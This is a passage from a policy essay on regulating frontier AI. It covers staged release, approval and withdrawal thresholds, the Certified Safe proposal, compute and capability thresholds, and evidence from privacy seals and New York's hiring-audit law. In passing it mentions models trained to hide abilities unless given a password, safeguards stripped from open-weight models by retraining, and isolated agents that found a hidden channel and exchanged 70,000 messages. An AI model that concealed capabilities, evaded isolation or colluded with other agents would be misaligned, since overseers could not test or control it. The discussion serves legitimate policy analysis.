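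The more serious difficulty is that Acemoglu and Lensman assume learning about risks depends only on time, not on how widely the technology is used. They defend this as a simplification, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. That is plausible for a misuse that experts can demonstrate in a laboratory, such as AI-assisted hacking, but much less plausible for a risk that depends on how frightened patients describe a stroke. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early adoption might speed up learning, and leave experiments in a few sectors to future work.

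In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a company deciding how far to scale up a technology that it cannot scale back down. Evidence arrives both as the scale grows and as time passes. The company may know more than the regulator. It may also be too keen to scale up, because it bears only part of the harm if things go badly or takes an outsized share of the gains if they go well.

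In a model where society has more to lose than the company does, the regulator can get the best guaranteed result by capping how far the company may scale up in each period and moving the cap as evidence arrives. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose itself on the evidence it has. A company that knows nothing more will usually scale up to the cap. A company that stays below it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more evidence. Because society has more to lose, a reason for caution that persuades the company is good enough for society as well. The result is therefore, on average, at least as good as if the regulator had controlled the technology directly.

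In the model, this guarantee holds regardless of what the company knows or how keen it is. A tax designed for one company's incentives might work better for that company, but could go badly wrong if the regulator had misjudged those incentives. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the adjustable cap is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never later prefer to replace. If the regulator might later replace a policy, a company might rush ahead or hold back in the hope of getting the rules rewritten.

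The guarantee does not protect against a regulator that misreads the evidence or cannot measure how far a company has scaled. It also does not determine how high the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature in hindsight, and that AI may still be some distance from needing any limit.

### Why approval and withdrawal need different thresholds

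*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a single product from its first tests to its possible withdrawal. The probability that the product is good, q, rises or falls as evidence comes in. Collecting evidence costs money before release and is free afterwards, but after release a bad product does harm while the evidence accumulates.

An authority that cared only about society's welfare would use three thresholds. To use invented figures, it might abandon a product in testing if q fell to 0.4, release it if q reached 0.8, and keep testing while q stayed between those values. After release, it would withdraw the product if q fell to 0.6. The withdrawal threshold always lies between the other two or equals one of them.

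So if q is 0.7, the authority should leave a product on sale but should not yet approve one that is still in testing. The decisions differ because a little more testing before release may prevent harm and sacrifices little, whereas withdrawal is final in this model and ends any chance of learning that the product is worth keeping. With the payoffs from Gans's example, a product breaks even at q = 0.75, but the authority should withdraw it only if q is somewhat lower than that.

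Without regulation, companies would not choose these thresholds. Henry and colleagues assume that a company earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so it would release the product immediately and never withdraw it. The best remedy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than its maker.

Liability is enough if the company that makes a product pays for all the damage it does and keeps all the gains, because the company will then choose the right three thresholds on its own. If much of the benefit goes to others, the same liability makes the company give up on testing too soon and withdraw the product too readily.

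A power to order withdrawal is gentler on the company than liability. The authority can withdraw the product at the same point as liability would, but the company keeps its earnings until then, so it has more reason to continue testing. However, withdrawal power alone lets the company decide when to release the product.

Requiring approval as well gives the authority control of both release and withdrawal, which works better than liability when the benefits to others are large. If those benefits are large enough, Henry and colleagues would make both standards more lenient than the ideal and shield the company from liability, since the main danger is that the company will stop developing something valuable. When the benefits to others are smaller, the best policy sets approval and withdrawal at the ideal thresholds and uses liability to discourage the company from continuing when prospects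 are poor.

The medical assistant may help patients far more than it enriches its maker, which would favour approving it under fairly lenient standards. This conclusion should not be extended casually to every frontier AI system, because the theoretical model behind it assumes that a company's test results are public and that the company can pay any liability the law imposes. In practice, AI companies see their own test results first, and none could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic.

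### Who looks for the harm before release?

A regulator that acts effectively after a product's release can weaken a company's reasons to look for harm beforehand. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) shows how this happens when a company divides its resources between developing a product and investigating its possible harm. Spending more on investigation makes the company more likely to discover how harmful the product is, but less likely to finish it. Whatever the company discovers becomes public. Once the product is on the market, and not before, the regulator can investigate, fine the company if it has proof of harm, or ban the product, sometimes without proof.

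If a product's expected harm is smaller than its total value to consumers and the company, an efficient regulator will allow it when nobody knows how harmful it is. The company then does not look for evidence, because evidence could only lead to fines or a ban.

Now suppose the expected harm is larger than the product's value. An efficient regulator bans the product unless someone shows that its harm is tolerable. This would give the company a reason to investigate if it could keep some of the profit from an approved product. But the regulator in this model cares about consumers and not about profits, and it investigates enough only if it can collect the largest possible fine from a product it allows. That fine takes all of the company's profit, so the company gains nothing by avoiding the ban and again does not investigate.

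Figueroa and colleagues work through an example in which a product is worth 1 to consumers and 1 to the company. When the expected harm is 1.49, the company should ideally spend 40 per cent of its resources on investigation, but under the best available rules it spends nothing. When the expected harm is 1.65, the best rules keep fines below the company's profit and let the regulator ban the product without proof. The company then spends 38 per cent, compared with an ideal of 43 per cent.

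If the authority is certain to ban anything whose harm is unknown, the ban amounts to an approval regime, because a company has to produce evidence before it can earn any money. This restores the company's incentive to investigate, but makes it so strong that the company spends more on investigation than is good for society. Approval therefore has the advantage of making companies produce evidence, regardless of how well the authority judges it.

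Competition leads each company to investigate less, but it doesn't always make the harm less likely to be discovered. In another of their examples, a company without rivals spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on investigation, which gives it a 47.5 per cent chance of discovering the harm. When two companies compete for the whole market and resources largely decide the winner, neither investigates. When luck plays a large part in deciding the winner, each spends about 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of them discovers the harm rises to 52 per cent.

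That improvement depends on each company's findings applying to its rival's product and becoming public. Frontier models share many hazards, but a company that finds one in its own model may keep quiet about it. Figueroa and colleagues leave concealment to later work. They also focus on products that are hard for their makers to change, which describes an open-weight model better than one that runs on its maker's servers. A company can often repair a fault in a model on its own servers within days, which gives it another reason to look for faults. They add that an assumption behind their results may fail for technologies whose capabilities appear suddenly as they scale up, and the same rules could then lead to more than one outcome.

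### How well the assumptions fit AI

Gans assumes that a full release exposes any harm by the end of the first period, but some harms of AI may take much longer to appear. If a full release exposed a harm by then in only half of cases, the limit for a reversible release in his example would fall from 0.39 to 0.30. Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that some side effects become visible only after enough time, so more users would not necessarily reveal a harm sooner. Meanwhile, as Collingridge warned, a release that was reversible at first can become irreversible. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove by the time anyone can show that they harm learning.

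Some harms appear only after people have used a system for some time. This is a good reason to expand slowly but a poor reason to release nothing, because these harms will never show up in a system that nobody uses. A few schools using a model for several years would provide better evidence about it than either a ban or a national launch.

All of these models also rely to some degree on treating a lack of reported harm as evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on r, the probability that someone would have noticed the harm if it existed. After a period with no reports, the probability of harm falls from μ to μ(1 − r)/(μ(1 − r) + 1 − μ). If μ is 0.3 and r is 0.9, it falls to 4 per cent. If r is only 0.1, perhaps because patients rarely learn that an answer was wrong, it falls only to 28 per cent, which is still too high for release in Gans's example. An authority that mistook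 poor monitoring for good monitoring would conclude from the same lack of reports that the system was safe. One way to check the monitoring is to take errors that the company already knows about and count how many of them reached the authority through user reports.

The absence of a disaster is also evidence only about the system that people have been using. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology improves for decades while the probability of disaster only falls. AI companies replace their systems within months, and if each new system brings new ways to do harm, the earlier years without a disaster are less reassuring.

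Catastrophic damage changes the results more than any other factor. Gans considers ordinary harms, such as lost jobs, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. If the damage, d, is 1,000 instead of 4, an authority that cannot learn should release a system only if the probability of harm is below 0.10 per cent. Learning from a reversible release raises that limit to just 0.19 per cent. These calculations measure a potential loss by its size multiplied by its probability, so people who especially fear ruin would set both limits lower.

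Tests would also have to be far better. With d at 1,000 and the probability of harm at 1 per cent, waiting for a test is worthwhile only if it catches more than 90 per cent of harmful systems. If the probability of harm is one half, the test must catch 99.9 per cent. Few tests of frontier models could be shown to catch that many, because it is hard to show even that ordinary failures are rare.

The power to withdraw an AI system helps less when withdrawing it wouldn't undo the harm. If someone used an AI model to create a contagious virus, the virus would keep spreading even if the company switched the model off the same day. Evidence about such a harm is useful only if it comes before the harm, from tests or from smaller incidents with weaker systems.

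## Why require approval before release?

If evidence about a catastrophe is useful only before the catastrophe happens, someone has to collect it before the system is released. A company eager to launch has little reason to spend months doing this unless it needs an authority's approval to launch. Supporters of requiring approval make several arguments, which do not all lead to the same rule.

### Harms that nobody can take back

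Being able to withdraw an AI system helps a lot when the system sometimes gets a dose wrong, but very little when one failure does most of the damage. This argument therefore supports requiring approval mainly for the few systems that could cause a catastrophe with a single failure.

A company can also lose control of a model through theft. A trained model is in practice a file of numbers, called weights, and a thief who copies the file has the model without paying the hundreds of millions of dollars it may have cost to train. *Certified Safe* cites 2024 research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that AI companies' security was inadequate and that even large investments might not keep out a determined state.

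A company that publishes a model's weights chooses to give up control of it. People who download the model can retrain it to remove its safeguards, so an authority would have to judge what the model can do without them. *Certified Safe* proposes that testers use whatever methods will be available to users after release, which for an open-weight model include retraining. An authority might therefore approve a model as a service on its maker's servers but refuse to approve the same model as a download. However, a national authority could not stop its citizens from downloading a similar model published by a foreign company.

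Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, examine how well the drug approval model would suit frontier AI. They warn against basing regulation solely on the worst imaginable outcome. Anyone can imagine an AI system ending the world, and a regulator that applied its strictest rule every time someone did so would approve nothing.

### Damage that companies do not pay for

Suppose another month of testing would cost a company $100 million in lost sales and would remove a 1 per cent chance that its model does $50 billion of damage. The testing would prevent $500 million of expected damage, so it is well worth it to society. But if the company has only $5 billion, it can't pay more than that, whatever a court awards. Its own expected loss from skipping the testing is therefore only $50 million, so it does better by launching now.

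Competition gives developers even more reason to avoid the delay. *Certified Safe* cites a July 2024 Washington Post report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to speed through testing to meet a launch date.

This argument shows that companies will take too much risk, but remedies other than approval could correct that. Liability works when a company can afford to pay for the damage it causes, and compulsory insurance could cover somewhat larger damages. Approval becomes more attractive as the possible damage grows beyond what any company or insurer could pay.

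### Leverage before release

The FDA has the most power just before a drug goes on sale, according to the AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), because the company cannot market the drug to doctors without the agency's consent. Afterwards the FDA can still monitor the drug and seek a recall, but it has less power to act and a poorer record of success. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies. Fines are a weak substitute for the power to refuse approval, since rich technology companies often treat them as a routine expense.

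Drug companies also expect to submit new products for approval later, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. AI companies would return even sooner, because competitors overtake each frontier model within about a year.

A regulator that can order any model off the market already has some of this leverage, but *Certified Safe* exaggerates when it calls such a regulator an approval regulator in all but name. If a regulator with only withdrawal power is short of staff or unsure what to do, the model stays on sale and gains customers who will object to losing it. Under an approval regime, the same hesitation keeps the model off the market, which gives the company a strong reason to help the regulator decide.

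### Evidence that nobody would otherwise collect

The legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who advised the AI Now Institute, has argued that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency pushed companies to find out. Companies had to run trials to enter the market, and the FDA published much of what they submitted, along with its own analysis, which sometimes contradicted the companies' analysis. Doctors, insurers and researchers could then use the results. On this view, approval is valuable even if the regulator's decisions are only fairly good, because the whole field learns from the evidence.

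*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if governments regulate only after they have strong evidence of harm, they will neglect risks that nobody has had to study. It concludes that the first aim of regulation should be to get those risks studied.

AI companies tend to prefer red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its faults. The AI Now Institute objects that the company chooses the tests and the measures, and that finding faults does not show whether the product works. The FDA requires proof of benefit as well as safety, because whether a risk is worth taking depends on the benefit. An authority that did the same might ask the maker of the medical assistant to show that patients who use it do at least as well as patients who phone a nurse.

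The FDA deserves only part of the credit. Carpenter and Ezell describe its standards as growing alongside advances in pharmacology and in cancer trials that other institutions ran. A government can also demand evidence without holding a veto. A 2023 US executive order, for example, required developers of the largest models to report certain test results. Such a requirement would bring some of the benefit of a veto with fewer drawbacks. But a company that only has to report can run a weak test, report it truthfully and launch the next day. A regulator with a veto can require a better test before the launch.

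### A design for approving frontier models

*Certified Safe* describes a hypothetical US agency that can require approval before training and again before deployment. A company first reports how much computation it plans to use. If the total exceeds 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a purpose), the project needs approval. The agency may also review a slightly smaller project or one with an unusual design.

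The company then applies for permission to train. It describes the model, the data and the planned use, and shows that its data centres can resist theft. It also forecasts what the model will be able to do at several stages of training, with a margin of error. A board of officials and independent experts checks the forecast and uses it to decide what precautions the company must take. If the forecast is too high, the company pays for unnecessary precautions, and if it is too low, the company risks having its training interrupted. The board could halt training if a model matched the best existing systems a third of the way through and seemed likely to improve much further.

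While the model trains, the agency and the company draw up FAA-style requirements for release. One FAA rule requires an aircraft's emergency lights to stay bright enough for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. The Airbus A380 also had to meet 32 special conditions because parts of its design were new. An AI requirement might set the highest acceptable rate of biased answers on a particular test. If the half-trained model turned out to be able to use websites by itself, the agency might add a condition that it obey the files site owners use to tell automated visitors what to leave alone.

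After training, the company carries out the agreed experiments and tries to draw out the model's worst behaviour. The agency has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, ideally without revealing in advance which ones. It also develops its own private tests. These precautions matter because companies can cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that reduced emissions in the laboratory but not on the road, and an AI developer could train a model to hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. If the model fails a requirement, the company can offer more evidence, change the model and repeat many of the tests, or apply for a narrower use.

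When a model is approved, the company receives a document that states how it may deploy the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The company and the agency retest the model from time to time with the newest techniques. The company reports incidents and near misses, inspectors visit, and the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval. The company must give notice before it retrains the model to fix a fault, but it can usually keep the model running while the agency repeats some of the tests. This partly answers the complaint that approval delays repairs.

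*Certified Safe* lists 13 possible obstacles and rates five as needing much more work. Two of these are that nobody yet knows how to write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, or how to prove that a model meets each one. The FAA can limit the expected casualties from a commercial space launch to 0.0001, but nobody can calculate such a figure for a frontier model. The other three are secret deployment, a computation threshold that goes out of date, and the risk of slowing American companies.

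The obstacles weaken an approval more than they weaken a refusal. The agency could still stop a model that failed a good test, but approving a model would not give the public the kind of assurance that approving an aircraft does.

### Where medicines are a poor guide

Drug approval depends on conditions that frontier AI meets only in part. A drug regulator generally knows who is developing a drug, whether it has been tested and what is likely to go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell give the example of liver damage, which researchers have studied for decades. Many drugs strain the liver, and a trial with enough patients shows how often a new drug damages it.

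The harms that most worry people about frontier AI have no such record. Some take known forms but have unknown probabilities, and others may be harms nobody has imagined. Regulators can then assume that nothing worse can happen than what has already happened, which Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors ran stress tests on institutions, but the tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Red teaming has the same weakness, because testers try only the attacks they can think of.

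AI development is also harder to observe than drug development. A drug trial involves registered compounds, hospitals and many outside professionals, whereas an AI company can test or alter a model on its own computers. US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable oversight of AI developers. Very large training runs are easier to detect because they need big data centres and the firms that rent out computing power can notice them.

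Carpenter and Ezell think that common international rules are far more important for AI than for medicines. If one country approves a bad heart drug, its own patients suffer most of the harm, but a model that helps someone start an epidemic exposes people everywhere, including those whose governments refused the model. Strict rules in one place may also send developers elsewhere.

They still think approval might work later, once governments have learned more. Drug approval took most of a century to develop, and the first US drug law let the government remove products from the market but not block them before sale. Regulators could learn how to define an AI system, test it and catch violations from lighter rules, such as registering models and reporting incidents.

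Regulators might also find early signs that can stand in for outcomes that take years to measure. For example, the FDA sometimes accepts a shrinking tumour as a sign that a cancer drug works. For the medical assistant, the share of simulated stroke patients it sends to hospital could stand in for lives saved.

Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning in this way has a serious drawback, because the world may struggle to recover from the most severe harms. The risks that most justify approval therefore also leave the least time to learn how to do it well. A government that accepts both points might start with a veto over a few dangerous abilities that it can already test for, and use lighter rules for everything else.

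### What the regulator would be approving

Every patient who takes an approved drug takes the same molecule, so regulators can combine thousands of separate reports as evidence about one product. An AI model is much easier to change. Its maker can fine-tune it, and customers can add instructions, data and software that give it new abilities. If 1,000 incident reports come from 200 different versions of an assistant, the regulator may have only about five reports on each version and no sure way to tell which reports can be pooled.

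The regulator also has to decide when a modified model counts as a new one and needs its own approval. Requiring approval for every change would force a company to reapply to fix a small fault, but exempting most changes could let an approved model gradually become one that nobody has examined. A fixed limit on the size of the change would not help much, because a large amount of retraining may only improve the model's French, while a small amount can remove safeguards.

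*Certified Safe* proposes requiring approval for the model itself and leaving the products that others build on it to other rules. This keeps the number of applications for approval small, but it would miss many faults. The medical assistant's paracetamol error came from its stored record of the user's weight, which is part of the app around the model, so a review of the model alone could easily have missed it.

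The AI Now Institute thinks FDA-style approval suits finished applications better than general-purpose models, because a regulator can say what a medical assistant is for and test whether it does that safely. A general-purpose model has no definite list of uses to test. But there are far more applications than frontier models, and Carpenter and Ezell point out that the businesses behind them often lack the expertise, money and inside knowledge to test the underlying model properly. The AI Now Institute would therefore at least require developers to document their general-purpose models, including the training data, so that application makers and their regulators can use that information.

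### Thresholds based on computation or capability

A regulator that wants to approve models before training has to decide which ones to cover before they exist. The amount of computation is a convenient test, since a company knows it in advance and cannot easily hide the expense. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, and many rules use the same figure. The AI Now Institute criticised the threshold because it exempted every model in use in 2024 and because the danger of a system depends closely on where people use it.

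A fixed threshold also lets more capable models through as training methods improve. *Certified Safe* cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that would have needed 10^26 operations in August 2024 would need about 9 × 10^24 by December 2026. It would then not need approval unless the agency made an exception for it.

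Lowering the threshold to keep up would bring in more and more developers, because computation is also getting cheaper. *Certified Safe* reports a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024 would fall from more than $150 million to $1 million by 2028, and to less than $100,000 before 2030. That last sum would buy about three advanced AI chips at around $30,000 each. An agency designed to examine a few giant projects could not examine everyone who has that much money.

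A capability threshold would follow the danger more closely, because it would apply to any model that can do a specified thing, however little it cost to train. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says some developers already name in advance the abilities that would pose an intolerable risk without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make and use biological weapons.

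Such a threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research, has warned that capability evaluations are "not on track for the role they are expected to play". As the laboratory trial with novices showed, a written test and a practical one can produce very different results for the same danger. A company that tests its own model may also avoid regulation by making little effort to bring out the model's abilities. Models can also gain abilities after the test. When researchers found that asking models to reason step by step improved their answers, existing models became more capable without retraining.

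Capability thresholds also can't determine who needs permission to train, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The two kinds of threshold work better together. A fairly low computation threshold could require a company to notify the regulator and run tests, which is a small burden if the model proves harmless. The test results could then determine whether the model needs approval. *Certified Safe* suggests a similar system of tiers and would also let the agency consider a company's record. That would help with capable models that fall below the computation threshold, since a company that has built one frontier model is an obvious candidate to build another.

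### Where the checkpoint should sit

Public release is the easiest moment to define, but a company may have used a model internally for months by then. Its staff may have given the model access to their code and let it help build its successor. During that time, someone could steal or misuse the model, or it could do damage on its own, without the company breaking a rule about public release.

Approval before training comes early enough to prevent all this. At that stage the regulator can check whether the data centre is secure, which makes it a sensible point for dealing with theft, but it has only a forecast of whether the model will be safe. *Certified Safe* accepts that a first version of its scheme might require approval only before release and add the earlier step once models become more tempting to steal. Carpenter and Ezell raise the further possibility of approving the large data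 centres where companies train and store their models.

Another checkpoint could come between training and internal use. The rule would have to allow some use without approval, because testing a model requires running it. It might let a company run a new model in a closed test environment but require approval before the model gets access to the internet, the company's own code or customers' data. This would cover many of the harms that a check at public release misses. But it would slow research, including safety research, and the regulator would have trouble enforcing it.

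*Certified Safe* treats secret internal use as one of the hardest violations to detect. Developers would be most tempted to use a system secretly when they seemed close to building a very valuable one. The paper recommends protecting employees who report violations, and perhaps rewarding them. A Volkswagen employee who defied his supervisors' instructions was the first to tell regulators about the emissions devices.

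The medical assistant needs a later review. It can do little harm to patients while only its developers are using it, and reviewing the model would not show how each clinic will set it up. The best time to examine it may be just before a clinic connects it to the prescribing software.

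## What harm can certifying too early do?

Suppose the regulator approves the medical assistant just before a clinic connects it to the prescribing software. The review halves the assistant's rate of wrong doses, from one in 1,000 answers to one in 2,000. But the clinic's doctors, who caught 90 per cent of its errors while they distrusted it, relax once it has official approval and catch only half. Wrong doses now reach patients once in 4,000 answers instead of once in 10,000, so patients are worse off even though the assistant makes fewer errors.

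Critics of early certification expect this harm and several others. Depp argues from free-market economics for the Committee for Justice, a Washington advocacy group. Daniel Castro wrote *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* (2026) for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson made an earlier version of the case in *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”* (2023), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. All of them offer mostly argument. The best evidence comes from online privacy and hiring software, two fields where people began issuing seals or audits before anyone had settled how to do it well.

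### False confidence

The figures for the clinic are invented, but *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) reports real ones for websites. Edelman compared about half a million popular sites, some of which had a privacy seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer. He used automated tests by SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each site's programs to check for spyware. He found that 5.4 per cent of the sites with a seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without one.

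Edelman's explanation is adverse selection. A dubious site has a strong reason to want a seal, and a certifier that checks little will give it one. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices, and the sites paid it up to $7,999 a year. It received 3,416 complaints from January 2003 onward and concluded that none required any member to change anything.

A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if good sites hold it more often than bad ones. In Edelman's data, 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. None of TRUSTe's 28 members in January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. However, Edelman had to judge the early members by their later behaviour.

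TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12 per cent of applicants never earned the seal and that all the others had to change something first. That does not answer the comparison, since a certifier can reject the worst 12 per cent of a bad group and still have members who are worse than average. A better defence would have been that the seal concerned privacy policies, and that TRUSTe's rules set no limit on spyware or on the amount of email a site sent. The seal may have been accurate about privacy policies while visitors took it as a sign of good conduct in general. People could misread an AI certificate in the same way, for instance by trusting an assistant's reassurance about a stroke when it was certified only for doses of common medicines.

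Stricter checking seems to help. BBBOnLine, a rival that evaluated applicants in more detail, had only three untrustworthy sites among 287, compared with about seven expected at the average rate. These numbers are too small to prove much, and the strictness also slowed certification. BBBOnLine built up a backlog, issued 631 certificates in all, and later closed the programme to new applicants. A government could probably examine a few frontier models a year with that much care, but not every application built on them.

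Doctors may become less careful once a system is certified, however good the certificate is. Adverse selection is easier to avoid, because it requires both a lax certifier and companies that can choose whether to apply. An approval regime removes that choice for every developer it covers, so dubious developers can't become overrepresented in the certified group by being the ones who choose to apply.

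The seal study also weakens Depp's own proposal to have customers, insurers and competing private auditors challenge developers' safety cases without any government certificate. Depp expects auditors to earn trust through reliable work, but TRUSTe, a private certifier, signed up far more sites than a stricter competitor did. When a company pays its own certifier, competition can reward leniency. Edelman suggests holding certifiers liable for careless certificates and publishing the complaints they receive. Either step would make Depp's market work better.

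### Knowledge that does not exist yet

Depp's deeper objection comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners cannot gather the knowledge they need because it is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, and some of it does not exist until those people act. Depp thinks the same is true of AI safety, because some knowledge appears only once people use a model, and rival companies find better safeguards by trying different ones. A bigger staff could help a regulator collect more of what people already know, but not what nobody has discovered yet. If the regulator writes today's best practice into a rule, companies have less reason to look for anything better.

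This is a good argument against a rule that claims to be complete, but a weaker one against testing before release. In Depp's main example, the OpenAI evaluation of July 2026, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found an unintended channel and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. The designers had not foreseen this, but they learned of it from an experiment rather than from selling a product. Realistic experiments can therefore provide some of the knowledge that Depp expects from the market, but sooner.

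Hayek's argument also depends on scattered knowledge reaching people who can act on it. In the markets he described, people get much of that knowledge through prices. If a parent notices that the assistant gave a child the wrong dose, no price changes, and unless somebody has set up a way to report the error, nobody outside the family may learn of it. So the argument supports incident reporting at least as much as it supports freedom to release systems.

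### Fixing the wrong measure

New York City's Local Law 144 is the clearest case of a measure that became law early. Since July 2023 it has required employers that rely on software to screen applicants to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor calculates the share of each racial group and sex that the software selects, then divides each share by the highest share. If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.8. Federal regulators have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum.

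When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, whatever cutoff the employer applies. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio between the two groups' rates is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 20, and 15 of those are men, a woman has a third of a man's chance of an interview, and the audit does not detect this difference. The required audit also leaves out age and disability.

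Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. At least one auditor had filled in applicants' scores with a random-number generator. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. If all the missing people belonged to whichever group was being measured, 70 per cent of the ratios could fall below 0.8; under a milder assumption, 28 per cent could. People still advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked the details of most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

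*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audits and 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants. The law applies only if the software replaces human judgement or weighs heavily in the decision. Each employer decides whether its own software does, so two employers with identical software can reach opposite conclusions. An outsider who finds no audit therefore cannot tell whether the employer is breaking the law, is outside its scope, or has no such software.

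The city's enforcement was poor too. Its consumer agency reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring software, 75 per cent never reached the agency responsible for them. The agency has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

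Most of these failures have little to do with timing. With what it knew in 2021, the city could have kept a public register of audits, defined the law's scope so that employers could not decide for themselves whether it applied to them, and trained its hotline staff. The median measure is a better example of harm from acting early, because the city settled on one statistic before anyone had seen how employers' cutoffs would affect it. Auditors and vendors then built their products around that statistic.

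*AI Certification*, a review of existing programmes, recommends basing certificates on lasting governance criteria, such as ethics training for developers, and adjusting the technical criteria as the technology changes. This would reduce the danger of locking in a bad measure, but a clinic would learn very little about an assistant's doses from a certificate showing that the developers attended a course.

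Thierer and Chilson argue that auditing an algorithm, unlike checking a ledger's arithmetic, requires someone to rank privacy, accuracy, safety and other values against each other, and that no ranking is scientifically correct. They are right, and better drafting cannot remove this difficulty, but it applies equally to a company that makes the ranking in private. A published requirement at least lets people see the choice and object to it.

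### Who can afford the review

Much of the cost of a review is the same for any company. If that fixed part is $5 million, it equals 0.01 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion and half for one that takes in $10 million. Depp adds that large developers can keep offices in Washington and place their experts on the committees that write standards, so they help choose the requirements their smaller rivals must meet. He draws on the economist George Stigler, who held that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Thierer and Chilson think the danger is greatest with an agency that oversees a single industry, since the agency and the established companies both prefer not to be disrupted. They were struck by how "chummy" Sam Altman and the senators were at the 2023 hearing where he proposed licences.

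A $5 million review is a small barrier to entry for frontier developers, because a company that can spend hundreds of millions of dollars training a model can also afford the review. Developers who publish open-weight models without much revenue are most at risk of being shut out, along with small companies that build applications, if the rule covers them. A high threshold for certification protects both groups.

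A certificate can even help newcomers. A clinic choosing between a famous company and an unknown startup can judge them by little except reputation, and credible outside evidence would reduce the startup's disadvantage. Edelman cites research which found that merchants on comparison-shopping sites could charge more without losing customers if they had seals. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar whom Depp quotes, thinks that testing is expensive but necessary for people to feel confident enough to adopt AI.

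Every serious certificate costs money, but whether it protects large companies from competition depends on who must have one and who pays for it. A government could test small developers' models at public expense. It would have more trouble keeping large companies from dominating the standards committees, because those companies employ many of the people who understand the subject.

### Delay and political pressure

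Castro points out that the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft, while AI companies often develop a model in months. The comparison exaggerates the likely delay, since much of an aircraft's review overlaps with building and flight-testing it, and an AI regulator could also start work during training. But even a short review matters when rivals overtake a frontier model within about a year. A 30-day review would take up about 8 per cent of that year, and the fourteen months that the medical assistant spent under review would take up all of it.

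Depp asks how much risk each additional safeguard removes and how much usefulness, privacy or speed it sacrifices. This is the right way to decide how long a review should last. It can favour a long review. A month spent testing whether a model helps people to make a virus may be a small sacrifice given the potential harm, whereas delaying a better translation tool by a month would deprive its users of some benefit and protect almost nobody. A single waiting period for all frontier models would be too long for some and too short for others.

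A legislature can set a deadline after which the company may release the model unless the agency objects. That limits the delay, but an understaffed agency then lets models through unexamined, which loses much of the benefit of requiring approval.

Castro also worries that a company which needs the government's permission for its next model can't risk quarrelling with it about anything else. His example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, which would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's commercial releases. The AI Now Institute admires the FDA for having this kind of power over drug companies, but it is much less attractive when the official who holds it wants something other than safety.

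Published criteria, written reasons and appeals to a court all restrict that kind of pressure, and the US government's reviews of models in 2026 without published criteria show what can happen without such safeguards. The safeguards work only to the extent that the criteria are specific. Nobody can yet write a complete list of requirements for a frontier model, so an approval agency will need some discretion, which officials can abuse. Better design can reduce this problem but cannot yet remove it. The problem hardly arises with a voluntary certificate from an independent body, because a product that is refused one can still be sold.

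Castro would go further and give up the veto. He compares AI models to speech and publishing, where American law generally punishes harm afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. He also wants Congress to fund more testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates frontier models in partnership with their makers. His comparison is much weaker for a model that can break into a bank's computers than for one that writes essays, and he calls the concerns about such attacks legitimate.

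### Models from elsewhere

A national certification rule may also push people towards uncertified models. Castro expects other countries to keep producing frontier models and American users to download the open-weight ones.

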